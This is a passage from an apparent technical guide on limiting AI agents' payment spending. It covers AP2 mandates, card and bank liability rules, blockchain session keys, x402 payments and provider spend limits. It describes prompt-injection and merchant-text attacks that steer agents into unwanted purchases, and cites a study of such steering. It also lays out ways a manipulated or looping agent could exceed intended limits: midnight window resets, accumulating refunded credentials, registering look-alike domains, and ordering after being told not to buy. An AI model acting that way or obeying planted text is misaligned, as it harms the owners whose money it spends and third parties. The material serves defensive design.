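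AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines conditions that fit the research agent fairly well. The owner can name the supplier, cap each payment at $5 and set a budget of $100 with at most fifty payments. The budget applies to the whole mandate, so to set a daily limit the owner has to issue a new mandate each day and have it expire when the day ends.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns the checks to different parties. The credential provider, such as a wallet company, releases the means of payment to the agent.

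| Check | Responsible party | AP2's wording |
|---|---|---|
| The purchase meets the user's conditions | Merchant | Must |
| Amount, payee and budget meet the conditions | Credential provider and, if applicable, the network | Must |
| The payment credential fits this checkout | Merchant's payment processor | Must |
| No overlapping purchases on one open mandate | Shopping agent | Must |
| Refuse overlapping purchases | Credential provider, network or processor | May |

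The card issuer is not one of AP2's five roles, though one company can take on several roles. PayPal says issuers and networks approve AP2 payments using standard risk models "supplemented by mandate context". An issuer may therefore consider the mandate, but AP2 doesn't require it to decline a charge that violates it. The payment mandate represents the purchase only as a digest of the checkout, so the credential provider can verify the amount and payee without learning which items the agent bought.

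The rule on overlapping purchases is the weakest of these checks. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it considers preventing prompt injection infeasible. Yet the rule requires the agent to avoid using one open mandate for several purchases, while the other parties may refuse such purchases but don't have to. Suppose an open mandate has a $5 cap and no budget. A manipulated agent could sign twenty $5 purchases, and each would pass the amount check even though the total was $100. A budget condition helps because whoever verifies it has to add up the earlier payments. If two credential providers accept the same mandate, they also have to share that total.

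The specification is also inconsistent about units. It defines the cap on a payment as a whole number of cents, but one example gives it as 100.50. In another example on the same page, a $200 cap appears as 20000. If the owner wrote 500 for $5 and a verifier read the number as dollars, the agent could pay $500.

Mandates limit an agent only where the other parties use them. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a verifier to reject any condition it doesn't recognize, so the verifier can't silently ignore a limit. But a merchant can reply that it doesn't support mandates, and the agent may then switch to an ordinary checkout. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, part of a protocol for checkouts between agents and merchants, applies mandates only if both sides support them. Once both agree to use mandates, the merchant must reject a purchase without one, and neither side can return to an unprotected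 checkout.

An agent with an ordinary card number can avoid all of these controls by choosing a shop that doesn't use mandates. The $5 limit is binding only if the credential provider acts as a gateway and the agent has no other way to pay.

### Who bears the loss

Where the limit is set can also determine who pays for a mistake. Suppose the agent pays $250 when the owner allowed only $5. If the $5 limit was only in the agent's code, the issuer approved a charge that broke none of the rules it had been given. If the owner set the limit on the card, the issuer should have declined the charge. If the merchant collected more than the approved amount, the issuer's record shows the difference.

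In Stripe's example, the owner uses that record to dispute $17 of the $92 charge, because the issuer approved only $75. The owner has 110 days after the charge clears to submit the dispute, which Stripe then sends to the card network. The record gives the owner a good argument but doesn't guarantee a refund.

For US consumers, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts. It protects consumers against unauthorized transfers, but not against transfers by someone they gave the card to, unless they have told the bank that this person is no longer authorized. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when that person exceeds the consumer's permission. If someone lends a debit card to a relative for $5 of groceries and the relative spends $250, the cardholder bears the whole loss.

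Some executives told the Journal that their banks plan to tell customers that letting an agent use a card is equivalent to giving the card to relatives or friends. On that view, a private instruction to the agent wouldn't protect the customer, and it would be important to tell the bank promptly when the agent should no longer make payments.

Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which generally caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. An agent that received the card number from its owner may well have apparent authority, even for a purchase the owner forbade.

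Neither rule has been tested on AI agents. Both rules refer to a person who uses the card, and an agent is software. A court might treat the agent's payment as the consumer's own act, or it might treat the agent like the relative. Prompt injection makes the question harder. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the card through fraud or robbery, but an attacker who manipulates an agent may never obtain the card number. It is unclear whether the payment would then count as the attacker's or the consumer's.

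Companies that pay by bank transfer are subject to a different rule, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted. It covers transfers such as wires but not card charges. Under Article 4A, a bank can hold a customer to an unauthorized payment order if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith and complied with any written agreement or customer instruction that restricts which orders it may accept.

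A company could therefore tell its bank in writing to reject any order above $5,000 from the agent's login. If the bank carried out an unauthorized order for $50,000 anyway, it could not rely on the security procedure alone to charge the company. The bank may ignore an instruction that conflicts with its written agreement with the company or arrives too late to act on. A limit in the agent's code gives the company no such argument against the charge, because the bank never received it.

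Article 4A's application to AI agents is also untested. The article counts an order as authorized if the law of agency binds the customer to it, and courts developed that law for people who act on behalf of others. If a court decided that a company is bound by whatever its software sends, the $50,000 order would be authorized and the company would need another claim against the bank, such as breach of contract.

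Visa plans to keep its usual approach to disputes. Forestell said Visa will ask whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged a harder case, in which both did their part but something went wrong in between, and said Visa is changing its tokens and data collection to prevent it. AP2's mandates and receipts could provide evidence in such a case, but the protocol leaves the dispute procedure to others. The evidence may also favor the merchant, such as when an unwanted purchase was within the limit.

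### Banks disagree about admitting agents

Banks have reacted differently to agents, partly because of uncertainty about losses. The Journal reported on the split on November 13, 2026, according to PYMNTS. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US credit-card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents when customers give them their card numbers. Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup with customers' permission.

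JPMorgan has also been slow to adopt the agent tokens that Stripe uses in Link, although the tokens hide the card number and carry the user's spending limit. Stripe's one-time virtual cards still work for Chase customers because Stripe charges the Chase card after the purchase. So the bank can refuse an agent that types in a card number but still pay for an agent's purchase through Stripe.

Such a block also depends on recognizing the agent. Executives at other large banks told the Journal that spotting and shutting off AI bots is difficult or even impossible. A $5 card limit doesn't require recognizing the agent, because the issuer applies it to every request, whether a person or an agent entered the card number. Some payment executives see reasons for caution, reporting more returns from agents' purchases than from people's, and more fraud, including purchases from fake shops that never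 deliver. The Journal gives no figures for either claim, and agents still make few card payments.

Banks agree more about deposit accounts. JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Capital One have all moved to restrict agents' access to these accounts, citing the safety of customers' personal information. An owner who wants an agent to pay from a bank account may therefore have to use a card or a payment service with its own limits.

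Merchants also set their own rules for AI agents. Amazon blocked purchases by Meta's Muse assistant in September, and United Airlines announced that it would keep personal AI assistants out of its booking systems. Walmart plans to let customers authorize agents and to distinguish the agents' purchases from the customers' own. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework that puts autonomous payment agents in the highest risk tier.

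## Limits enforced by blockchain accounts

A card's owner can choose only from the limits the issuer offers, and at Stripe the daily total may be up to 30 seconds out of date. On many blockchains, an account's owner can write the limit into a program that runs as part of the payment. The program can update the total in the same step that moves the money, so it always checks the next payment against the current total.

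### Why an ordinary account has no limit

Trail of Bits' *Six mistakes in ERC-4337 smart accounts* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of account on Ethereum. The ordinary kind, an externally owned account, can be controlled by anyone who has its private key and can't run custom logic. When a payment arrives, the network checks the signature, the transaction's sequence number and whether the balance covers the amount and the fee. If the account holds $3,000, the research agent can pay $250 by mistake or send all $3,000 to an attacker, and the network will treat either payment as valid.

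The other kind is a contract account, a program with its own address and balance. It can apply any rule in its code, such as a spending limit, but it can't start a transaction by itself.

### Three places for the limit

Zhang and colleagues call the places where a chain can enforce a limit authorization carriers.

The simplest limit is a token allowance. A token such as USDC is a contract that records how much each account owns and how much it lets other accounts spend. The owner approves the agent's account for $100, and the token contract subtracts each payment the agent makes from that allowance. A $250 payment fails, and the loop ends after fifty calls. But a plain allowance has no cap per payment, no list of payees and no daily renewal. A manipulated agent could send the whole $100 to an attacker at once, and a well-behaved agent has to wait for a new approval once it has spent the allowance.

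The owner can also put the money in an intermediary contract. The agent's account gets a role that lets it call the function for buying data but not the one for withdrawing money. The buying function pays only the supplier and refuses any amount above $5. This works only if every function that can move the money has a suitable check.

A smart account can also enforce the limit. It can apply different rules to each key, so the owner keeps full control while the agent gets a limited key.

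Zhang and colleagues also sort rules into three classes by how much they can express. The first limits which functions an agent may call, the second limits how much one transaction may move, and the third limits what the agent may do given its history. They mostly associate the first class with intermediaries, the second with allowances and the third with smart accounts, but an intermediary can keep a running total too. Their claim that current rules don't capture cumulative spending is too strong, because their own third class includes cumulative limits.

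### How a smart account handles a payment

Under ERC-4337, a standard for smart accounts on Ethereum, the agent's software builds a user operation, a message that contains the payment, a sequence number, fee settings and a signature. It sends the message to a bundler, a relay that simulates the operation, groups it with others and submits the group to a shared contract called the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint calls the smart account once to validate the operation, then again to execute it.

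The EntryPoint validates every operation in a group before executing any. Suppose the research agent has spent $98 and a group contains two of its $2 payments. If the account checks the total during validation but updates it only during execution, it checks both payments against $98 and accepts both, for a total of $102. *EIP-4337* (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021), an early draft of the standard, has a rule that bundlers include only one operation per account in a group. This avoids the problem if bundlers follow it.

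The draft also barred accounts from reading the clock during validation, because the time could change between the bundler's simulation and the real transaction. Under that rule, an account can't detect the start of a new day during validation, so it is safer to check and update the daily total together during execution.

### A session key step by step

To set up a session key, the agent's software generates a key pair and gives the owner the public half. The owner signs a transaction that registers this key with the smart account, with a cap of $5 per payment, a cap of $100 per day, the supplier's address as the only payee, and an expiry date a week away. To buy data, the agent signs a payment with the private half. The account's program then runs a check like this:

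```
pay(key, payee, amount, nonce, signature):
    s = sessions[key]
    require s exists and s is active
    require nonce is unused
    require signature covers this account, this chain,
            payee, amount and nonce
    require now < s.expiry
    require payee is in s.payees
    require amount <= s.payment_cap
    if now >= s.window_start + 24 hours:
        s.spent = 0
        s.window_start = now
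    require s.spent + amount <= s.daily_cap
    mark nonce as used
    s.spent = s.spent + amount
    transfer amount to payee
```

If any requirement fails, the payment reverts. The chain undoes every change the payment made, so no money reaches the payee and the total stays the same. The signature must cover the account and the chain. Otherwise, someone could copy it and use it on another account that accepts the same key.

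When the buggy agent signs a $250 payment to the supplier, the program compares the amount with the $5 cap and reverts the transaction. It would accept a mistaken payment of $4.80.

The looping agent makes fifty $2 payments in two and a half minutes. The next payment would bring the total to $102, so it reverts. Trail of Bits warns that once an ERC-4337 account has validated an operation, the account pays the bundler even if execution fails. At one attempt every three seconds, the loop could make 28,750 failed attempts before the total resets. If each cost a tenth of a cent, the fees would come to $28.75. The loop could then spend another $100 each day until the key expires, for a total of $700 over the week.

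The non-cooperative agent skips the checks in its own code and tries to send $250 to an attacker. The payment fails, as would a payment of $5, because the attacker isn't an allowed payee. The agent can't change the rules without the owner's key. It can still spend $100 a day on useless data from the supplier, because those payments are valid.

These results assume that the agent has only the session key. A newer standard, ERC-7702, lets an ordinary account run a smart account's code, but the original private key can still move everything in the account, so an agent that holds that key can bypass the limit.

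### Spending $200 around midnight

*Advanced contract account patterns*, a guide for developers on the Stellar blockchain, suggests a simple daily limit. The account divides the current time in seconds by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day, and resets its spending total whenever the whole-number result changes. This creates a fixed window that ends at midnight UTC.

As with a card limit that resets at midnight, the agent can spend two days' limits in minutes. A loop that starts at 23:57:30 spends $100 by midnight and another $100 by 00:02:30.

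A true rolling window counts all payments in the 24 hours before each new one. Just after midnight, the total would still be $100, so the account would reject every payment until the first $2 payment was 24 hours old, at about 23:57:30 the next evening.

Some limits described as rolling don't work this way. Klink's *Budgets*, which documents a payment wallet on the Solana blockchain, presents a rolling 24-hour window as protection against a burst of spending at midnight. But its total resets to zero with the first payment made at least 24 hours after the window opened, as in the pseudocode above. Suppose an agent with a $100 limit opens the window with a $2 payment at noon on Monday, then spends the remaining $98 just before noon on Tuesday. Its next payment, at noon or later, resets the total, so it can spend another $100 and pay out $198 in about five minutes.

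A true rolling window costs more to run because the account has to store the time of each payment, which means up to fifty records for the research agent. A cheaper approximation keeps one total for each hour. Any 24-hour period overlaps at most 25 clock hours, so the account can reject any payment that would bring the total for the current hour and the previous 24 above $100. Some money then becomes available again up to an hour late.

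An owner who has only a fixed window can keep spending within $100 in any 24-hour period by setting the cap at $50, because the period overlaps at most two windows. The agent can then make only 25 calls on an ordinary day.

### Three keys and one account

Suppose the owner runs three research agents from the same smart account and gives each a session key capped at $100 a day. If the program counts each key's spending separately, the agents can together spend $300 a day, or up to $600 in a short period spanning a reset, without any key exceeding its cap.

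To limit the total, the account needs a second counter that all keys share:

```
require account.spent + amount <= account.daily_cap
account.spent = account.spent + amount
```

This counter needs its own window and has to update in the same transaction as the key's counter. With a shared cap of $100, one looping agent could use up the other agents' money. If the owner also caps each key at $50, at least $50 remains for the others.

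Documented designs usually count spending separately for each key. Starknet Agentic's *Agent Account* applies limits per token and per session key, while Klink stores spending caps with each session. MetaMask reports the amount available under one delegation at a time. An owner using any of these should add up the caps before issuing another key.

### Three documented designs

Starknet Agentic has the simplest session rules of the three. The owner registers a key with a start time, an end time, one contract the key may call, one token and a spending limit for each 24-hour period. The counter resets after each period, so here too the agent can spend nearly twice the "rolling" limit around a reset.

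These rules include no per-payment cap or list of allowed payees. They limit which contracts the agent can call, but an agent paying in USDC calls the USDC contract no matter who receives the money. The account would refuse a $250 payment under the $100 limit, but a manipulated agent could send $100 to an attacker in one transaction. Setting the contract field to zero also allows the agent to call any contract, and setting the token field to zero removes the spending limit.

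The account counts approvals as well as transfers toward the spending limit. Otherwise, the agent could approve an attacker to withdraw $10,000 later without moving any money itself.

MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes* covers delegations, which let one account spend from another. When the agent uses a delegation, separate contracts check its conditions. A delegation can have a fixed total, like an allowance, a periodic limit that resets at the start of each period, or a streaming limit that releases money gradually. In MetaMask's example of a streaming limit, $10 is available at the start and another 10 cents is released every second until the total reaches $100 after fifteen minutes.

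Streaming slows a looping agent well before it reaches a daily limit. The research agent's owner could release $5 at the start and then $100 a day, at about 0.12 cents per second. The looping agent would make two payments immediately and then about one every 29 minutes, so it would spend $8 in the first hour. But unspent money accumulates, so after three idle days the agent could spend $305 at once if the delegation's maximum allowed it.

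Klink enforces some rules on its server and others on the blockchain. According to Klink's *Policies*, the server first checks the web address and the time of day, then signs the payment with the session key and submits it to Solana. A program on the chain checks the cap per payment, the daily cap, the expiry date and a list of up to ten payees. If an attacker takes over the server, the program still applies these checks.

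The on-chain check also enforces the cap when payments are simultaneous. Klink's server may approve two such payments using the same outdated total, but the on-chain program reverts the second if it would exceed the cap.

Klink keeps rules about web addresses off the chain because a blockchain payment goes to an account, not to a web page. It also argues that Solana programs can't easily forbid spending between certain hours, even in UTC. That seems overstated, since Klink's own program reads the time to check expiry dates, though local time is harder because of daylight saving.

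Klink's list of web addresses includes a field for a maximum price per call, but the current release doesn't enforce it. Klink also has no lifetime cap. Its formula for the maximum loss from a stolen key multiplies the daily cap by the hours until expiry, but it should multiply by the number of daily windows. For a key that lasts seven days with a $5 daily cap, the maximum loss is $35, whereas Klink's formula gives $840.

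For the research agent, the designs compare as follows:

| Rule | MetaMask periodic limit | Starknet agent account | Klink |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 per payment | Needs another condition | No | Yes |
| $100 per day | Resets each period | Resets after 24 hours | Resets after 24 hours |
| Only the supplier | Needs another condition | No | Yes |
| Expiry date | Needs another condition | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier's web address | No | No | Yes, off the chain |

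The developers wrote all of this documentation themselves. Starknet Agentic lists 110 tests of its contracts, but developers who test their own code can overlook the same cases in both the code and the tests.

### Fees, bugs and public rules

Registering a key, changing a cap or revoking a key usually requires a transaction with a fee. Fees also create a way around the limit, because a cap on USDC doesn't restrict what the account pays in ETH, the currency Ethereum uses for fees. Trail of Bits warns that if the signature doesn't cover the fee settings, a bundler can raise them and collect the difference. Even if it does, a manipulated agent could sign a very high fee for a $2 payment. The account should therefore cap fees too.

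The limit also depends on the program being correct. Zellic's *Session key maxAmount parameter is not stateful* describes an error in the smart account of Biconomy, a company that makes blockchain infrastructure. A session key with a maximum of 100 tokens could transfer 100 tokens repeatedly, because the program checked each transfer against the maximum without keeping a total. Zellic rated the error's severity critical but its likelihood low, because owners were supposed to give session keys only to trusted parties. An AI agent that reads untrusted web pages doesn't fit that assumption. Biconomy has since fixed the error.

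Quantstamp, another auditor, reported a similar problem in a smart account made by Alchemy, where holders of session keys could get around token spending limits. Bugs can also lead to losses. Verichains' *Lumi Finance Exploit* describes an attack on July 13, 2026, that took about $270,000 from smart accounts.

Repairing a faulty account may require new code, and whoever can install new code can also remove the spending limit. Starknet Agentic delays upgrades by five minutes by default, so the owner can cancel a malicious one, but only if someone is watching the account.

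On a public blockchain, other people can often read an account's spending rules. A supplier that learns of the research agent's $5 cap could raise its price from $2 to $5. Under a proposal for Tempo, a blockchain for payments, the chain would publish the amount of each payment made with a limited key and the limit that remains. The owner could use this information to monitor the agent, but others could use it to exploit the remaining budget.

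### Payments and revocations that come too late to undo

The owner may have months to dispute a card charge. A blockchain payment becomes final once the network can no longer replace the block that contains it, and the owner then usually has to ask the recipient to return the money. Brickken, which publishes software for x402 payments, tells developers that these payments are non-refundable.

Before a payment is final, its status can be uncertain. Zhang and colleagues note that payments can arrive late or out of order, and that an agent may retry because it sees an outdated status. If the retry is a new payment with its own sequence number, the account can accept both the original and the retry if they fit the cap.

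Revoking a key is also a transaction, so the key works until the chain processes the revocation. If this takes 30 seconds, the looping agent can spend another $20. A thief who sees the pending revocation could offer higher fees to have payments processed first. The remaining cap limits this loss, which is a good reason to keep caps small even when the owner can revoke a key.

Starknet Agentic lets the owner revoke every session key in one transaction. This doesn't cancel allowances the agent already granted, because the token contract stores those separately. If a manipulated agent approved a different attacker for $100 on each of three days, the attackers could still collect $300 after the revocation. The owner has to cancel the allowances too. A session key's expiry date takes effect without a transaction, but it also leaves allowances in place.

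### Which x402 payments an account cap covers

A smart account's daily cap may not apply to an ordinary x402 payment. For fixed prices on Ethereum and similar networks, x402's *Exact* scheme uses ERC-3009 transfers by default where the token supports them. The agent signs a transfer, and the seller's facilitator submits it to the token contract. If the money is in an ordinary account, no account program runs that could enforce a cap. The chain checks the signature and the balance, but any maximum price is enforced only by the software that signs the payment.

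Keeping the money in a smart account doesn't fully solve this. Some token contracts can check with a smart account whether a signature is valid, through a standard called ERC-1271. The published standard gives the account only a signature and a digest of the message, and forbids it from changing stored data during the check, so the account can't add the payment to a daily total. It could enforce the $5 cap if the signature field also contained the payment details, because it could check those against the digest. But an agent could still make any number of $5 payments this way, so an account with a daily cap should reject session-key signatures submitted through ERC-1271.

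Delegations avoid the problem. In MetaMask's *x402 Payments*, the buyer's smart account gives the facilitator permission to collect the money, with limits on the amount and the period. The chain checks these limits when the facilitator collects. However, the seller's software has to support this method, and r402, an independent x402 library, rejects such payments. Nevermined proposes a separate extension for smart accounts with session keys, which sellers would also have to support.

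On Solana, x402's standard facilitator software accepts only ordinary wallets by default. An operator can turn on support for smart wallets, but only for programs on an approved list. Klink isn't on the built-in list, so an operator would have to add it before the software could accept a direct payment from a Klink vault.

The way a seller charges also affects what the chain can count:

| x402 payment | What the chain limits |
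|---|---|
| Fixed price from an ordinary account | The signed amount and the balance |
| Fixed price with a smart account's signature | The same, plus any read-only checks by the account |
| Fixed price through a delegation | The delegation's limits, including a total per period |
| Variable price (*upto*) | The signed maximum for that request |
| Many small charges (*batch-settlement*) | The money deposited for those charges |

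With *batch-settlement*, the buyer puts money in escrow and signs small vouchers off-chain. The seller later redeems the vouchers together. If the research agent deposits $100, its smart account can count the deposit against the daily cap, but it can't check each voucher against the $5 cap.

Where the account can't enforce a limit, developers often rely on the x402 client, the software that reads the price and signs the payment. The documentation for Base, Coinbase's blockchain, shows how to check a cap per request and a cap per session before the client signs. thirdweb offers a function that compares the price with a maximum before it creates the payment. These checks would stop the research agent from accepting a $250 price, but an agent that can use the signing key without the client can skip them.

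A maximum price also doesn't limit the number of payments. Avery SDK's *Agent Spend Controls*, the documentation for another x402 client, says so and recommends a separate ledger for daily budgets. The client's default maximum is 100,000 of the token's smallest units, or 10 cents in USDC. A developer can set a different maximum for a particular tool, and a $300 maximum on one tool would override a $5 maximum for the whole client.

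The seller chooses the token, which can change the dollar value of a cap set in token units. A $5 cap in USDC is 5,000,000 units. If the seller asks for a dollar token with two decimal places, the same number of units allows $50,000, provided the wallet holds that much. The client should check which token the seller wants before it compares amounts.

An owner can use the account to partly limit ordinary x402 payments by giving the agent a separate wallet and a session key that can only top up that wallet. If the account limits top-ups to $100 in any 24 hours and the wallet starts empty, the agent can't spend more than $100 on its first day. Unspent money carries over, so the agent may be able to spend more than $100 on a later day, and the client still has to enforce the $5 cap.

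## What a limit at the payment rail does not catch

A payment rail usually has no record of what the owner asked the agent to do, so an unwanted payment goes through if it fits the limit. The rail needs little more than an amount, a payee and a date to refuse payments over the limit, as when an issuer with a $5 cap declines a $250 charge or a wallet that holds $100 can't pay out $101. An agent can also do harm without paying for anything, or run up a bill that arrives weeks later.

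### A shirt for less than $30

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

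An agent can order a shirt after the user has said not to buy it, because the user connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier. Many websites handle such connections with OAuth, a standard that gives an application an access token instead of the user's password. If the token permits checkout, it still does after the user says not to buy. Only the agent's provider has that instruction, so the retailer receives a valid token and ships the shirt, and a $30 card limit doesn't block the payment if the shirt costs $28.

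Zhang and colleagues call this kind of problem misuse under valid authorization. An owner grants a standing permission in advance, and nobody reconsiders its purpose when the agent later uses it to make payments. This can happen without an attack on the agent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to "book a good hotel in New York", which could book a much more expensive room than the user expected. A $500 limit would allow a $450 room even if the user had $200 in mind.

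Luitel proposes sending the task's limits to the checkout. The provider turns the user's request into rules that other companies can apply, such as fifteen minutes of searching, no purchases, and no transfer of purchasing power to another agent. The user approves these rules, and the provider signs a record that ties them to the user's account, the agent and the task. Every request then carries a random task reference, which also appears in each company's records. At checkout, the retailer compares the order with the signed rules and refuses it, although the token alone would have allowed it.

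AP2's mandates already do part of this, since they give the other parties in a purchase the conditions that the user signed. Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't determine who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its records.

Under the proposal, the retailer would enforce "do not buy", which would otherwise be a cooperative check. The user's sentence would still have to be translated correctly into rules, and many people won't read those rules closely before searching for a shirt. Retailers would also have to take part, because a shop that accepts the bare token would still sell the shirt. Luitel describes the design but reports no test of it. If a shop offers separate permissions for searching and ordering, the user can get much of the benefit today by granting only the search permission.

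A narrow payee list is another partial remedy. If the research agent's card works only at its data supplier, the agent can't buy a shirt. But a shopping agent needs access to many shops, and a payee list can't block an unwanted shirt without also blocking a wanted one from the same shop.

### What a valid signature leaves out

A payment signature covers fields such as the amount, the payee and the contents of the cart, but not the agent's reasons for choosing that cart. The signature is therefore just as valid when the agent chooses badly.

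Shopping agents read product descriptions, which merchants write. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested agents that use AP2 and found that merchant text could steer them into purchases that did not match the user's request. The signed carts still passed every check in the protocol. In one group of tests, the text made only a factual claim, with no instructions to the agent. In those tests, an agent using a small Gemini model, from the line that AP2's sample agents use by default, switched from a cheaper item to a more expensive one in 73.3% of attempts.

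The rate was only 1.2% for one model from another company, so training can probably reduce the problem. But buyers have no easy way to pick a resistant model, because Louck and colleagues found both resistant and vulnerable ones at the same prices and from the same vendors.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AP2 version 0.2, that valid signatures alone don't ensure a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand. The researchers demonstrated the attacks on a system they built because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. Neither paper shows how often real merchants steer agents this way.

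According to AP2's security document, conditions in the mandates, such as a cap on the amount or a list of payees, limit the damage in the worst case. This works only if a developer fills them in. AP2 comes with two sample shopping agents. One includes a payee list and a range of amounts. The other, for purchases that a user confirms in person, leaves the conditions out, so the software has nothing to check the purchase against and reports no violation.

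Even with a complete set of conditions, merchant text can still influence which permitted purchase the agent makes. Under a $30 cap, it could lead the agent to buy a $28 shirt instead of an $18 one from the same shop. The purchase would be within the cap, but the user would pay $10 more than necessary.

Louck and colleagues propose a further check that compares each line of the cart with the listing the user saw and blocks the cart if they differ. If the agent chose an expensive shirt that the shop listed accurately, they match, so the check can only ask the user to confirm spending that the original request didn't authorize. Stating a budget avoids most of these confirmations, but a more expensive choice within the budget then presumably goes through without one.

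It isn't obvious that a payment system should block all such steering. If a shop truthfully reports that the cheaper shirt is out of stock, the agent should choose another. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that persuasion, advertising and improper interference will be hard to distinguish in practice when the customer is software.

The signature also doesn't cover whether the goods arrive. Zhang and colleagues point out that x402 treats a transaction as complete once the payment settles, so a provider can collect a valid payment and deliver nothing. The research agent could buy fifty empty files at $2 each without exceeding any limit. One proposal they discuss, A402, completes the payment only when the provider releases a secret that depends on having done the work. This would stop a provider from taking the money and doing nothing, but the agent could still buy a poor dataset.

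### Harm that costs little or nothing

An agent can now open a Cloudflare account, register a domain name and put a website online through a system that Cloudflare designed with Stripe. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never receives the owner's card number. By default, Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month with any one provider.

The cap limits the owner's spending but not the losses an agent can cause other people. AgentLair's *Agent Payment Authorization* puts the price of a .com name at about $10 a year, so the $100 monthly cap allows ten. AgentLair, which sells a way to verify agents' behavior, warns that a manipulated agent could register sixty look-alike domains and finish the month $40 under the cap. Sixty names would actually cost about $600, and it is six that would leave $40. Even one name that imitates a bank may be enough to steal passwords, and the victims'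 losses don't depend on the price of the name.

A payee list is too coarse here because the same company sells domain names and hosting. An owner who allows payments to Cloudflare so that the agent can publish a report also allows it to buy domains. A limit on the action is more useful, such as withholding permission to register names or putting a gateway in front of the registrar that requires a person to approve each registration. AgentLair proposes a credential that commits the agent to a scope at the start of a session. A company like Cloudflare could check the credential before a sale, but AgentLair publishes no test results.

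A limit at the payment rail does not restrict an agent's use of free services, because there is no payment to refuse. For example, Cloudflare also offers temporary accounts that let an agent put code online before anyone signs up. It deletes them if nobody claims them within 60 minutes, which limits how long a forgotten site stays up.

Zhu and Wang, whose work on shared budgets came up earlier, examine this gap in a second paper. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, distinguish the money an agent spends from its authority, meaning what it is able to do. They give three examples:

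- An agent may spend $20 on one isolated server that can only read data. The price, the order and the delivery receipt are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.
- A task permits one active worker agent. The agent signs up under four names and gets four workers for free.
- An agent buys a service and gets a refund, but the credential that came with the service still works.

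Under the admission rule, refunds can let an agent collect working credentials without exceeding its budget. Suppose the budget is $20 and a credential costs $20. The agent buys one and gets a refund, and the ledger correctly returns $20 to the budget, so the agent can buy another. If refunded credentials still work, after n rounds the agent holds n of them and its net spending is zero. A spending limit can't prevent this, so the owner needs either a separate limit on live credentials or a rule that the provider must cancel a credential before the ledger restores the money.

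Zhu and Wang propose that a broker, a service outside the agent, receive and quarantine each new credential the agent acquires. The broker then finds out from the provider what the credential can actually do, and compares this with the task's rules and with everything else the agent already holds. What the agent already holds matters because an owner might, for example, let an agent read confidential data or publish to the web, but not both. If the credential passes, the agent gets a handle that works only through the broker, which checks again at each use.

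In Zhu and Wang's tests, the rules accepted all 20 permitted sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also ran 18 cases in which an agent's tool call could start a software container. Both permitted cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start. Because Zhu and Wang registered these cases themselves, the results are better evidence that the rules work as written than that they cover every attack. The design assumes that every acquisition passes through the broker and that the provider reliably reports what it sold.

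Cloud companies already do some of this. AWS separates permission to start a server from permission to give that server a particular role, so an owner can let an agent rent a $20 server without letting it give the server an administrator's powers.

### Usage that reaches the rail as an invoice

The overruns that developers reported in *Token Budgets* mostly came from model calls. Providers often charge for these, and for cloud services, after the customer has used them, so a limit on the card comes too late to prevent the overrun.

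Suppose each of the research agent's model calls costs 2 cents, and over a weekend the agent gets stuck and makes one every three seconds. That is 1,200 calls and $24 an hour, or $1,152 over 48 hours. The card has a $100 daily limit, but the provider doesn't charge the card until the end of the month, when the issuer declines the $1,152 charge. The agent has already used the service by then, so the owner presumably still owes the money, and the provider may cut off other work on the same account.

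The limit therefore has to apply where the agent consumes the service. Providers offer several controls for this, but some don't stop any spending. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes spend alerts, which help an owner track monthly costs, from hard limits, which make further requests fail. An owner can set a hard limit for an organization or for one project. OpenAI's *How can I set up prepaid billing* covers prepaid credits, and OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* covers limits for individual employees. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which handles model calls, has its own spending limit.

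| Control | At the limit | Delay or excess |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, spend alert | Requests continue | Doesn't cap spending |
| OpenAI API, hard limit | Requests fail | "Not instantaneous"; spending can slightly exceed the limit |
| OpenAI API, prepaid credits | Requests fail once credits run out | New credits may take a couple of minutes to appear |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, user limit | Further use stops | A task may finish slightly over |
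| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Blocks requests by default | Counts spending in real time |

OpenAI does not say how long its hard limit takes to take effect. As with Stripe's delayed totals, the excess is roughly the spending rate times the delay. The stuck research agent spends 40 cents a minute, so a ten-minute delay would cost $4, or $400 with a hundred such agents. A hard limit can also interrupt work unrelated to the loop, which is a good reason to give each agent its own project.

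An owner shouldn't assume that a setting called a "limit" will stop requests. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Project limits not being respected*, a user reported that project limits had turned into notifications. According to the user, OpenAI's support staff confirmed the change and acknowledged that the documentation was wrong. OpenAI's current documentation again describes limits that stop requests. An owner can check this in a few minutes by setting a very low limit on a test project and sending requests until one fails.

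Prepaid credit is the closest equivalent to a funded wallet. If the owner buys $50 of credit and nobody adds more, the loop ends when the $50 is gone. Automatic recharging can keep the loop running, because the account buys new credit whenever the balance falls below a threshold. OpenAI lets the owner cap these purchases per month. With a $50 balance and a $200 recharge cap, the loop could use up to $250 in a month. Manual purchases don't count toward the cap. Unused credits expire after a year, and OpenAI doesn't refund them.

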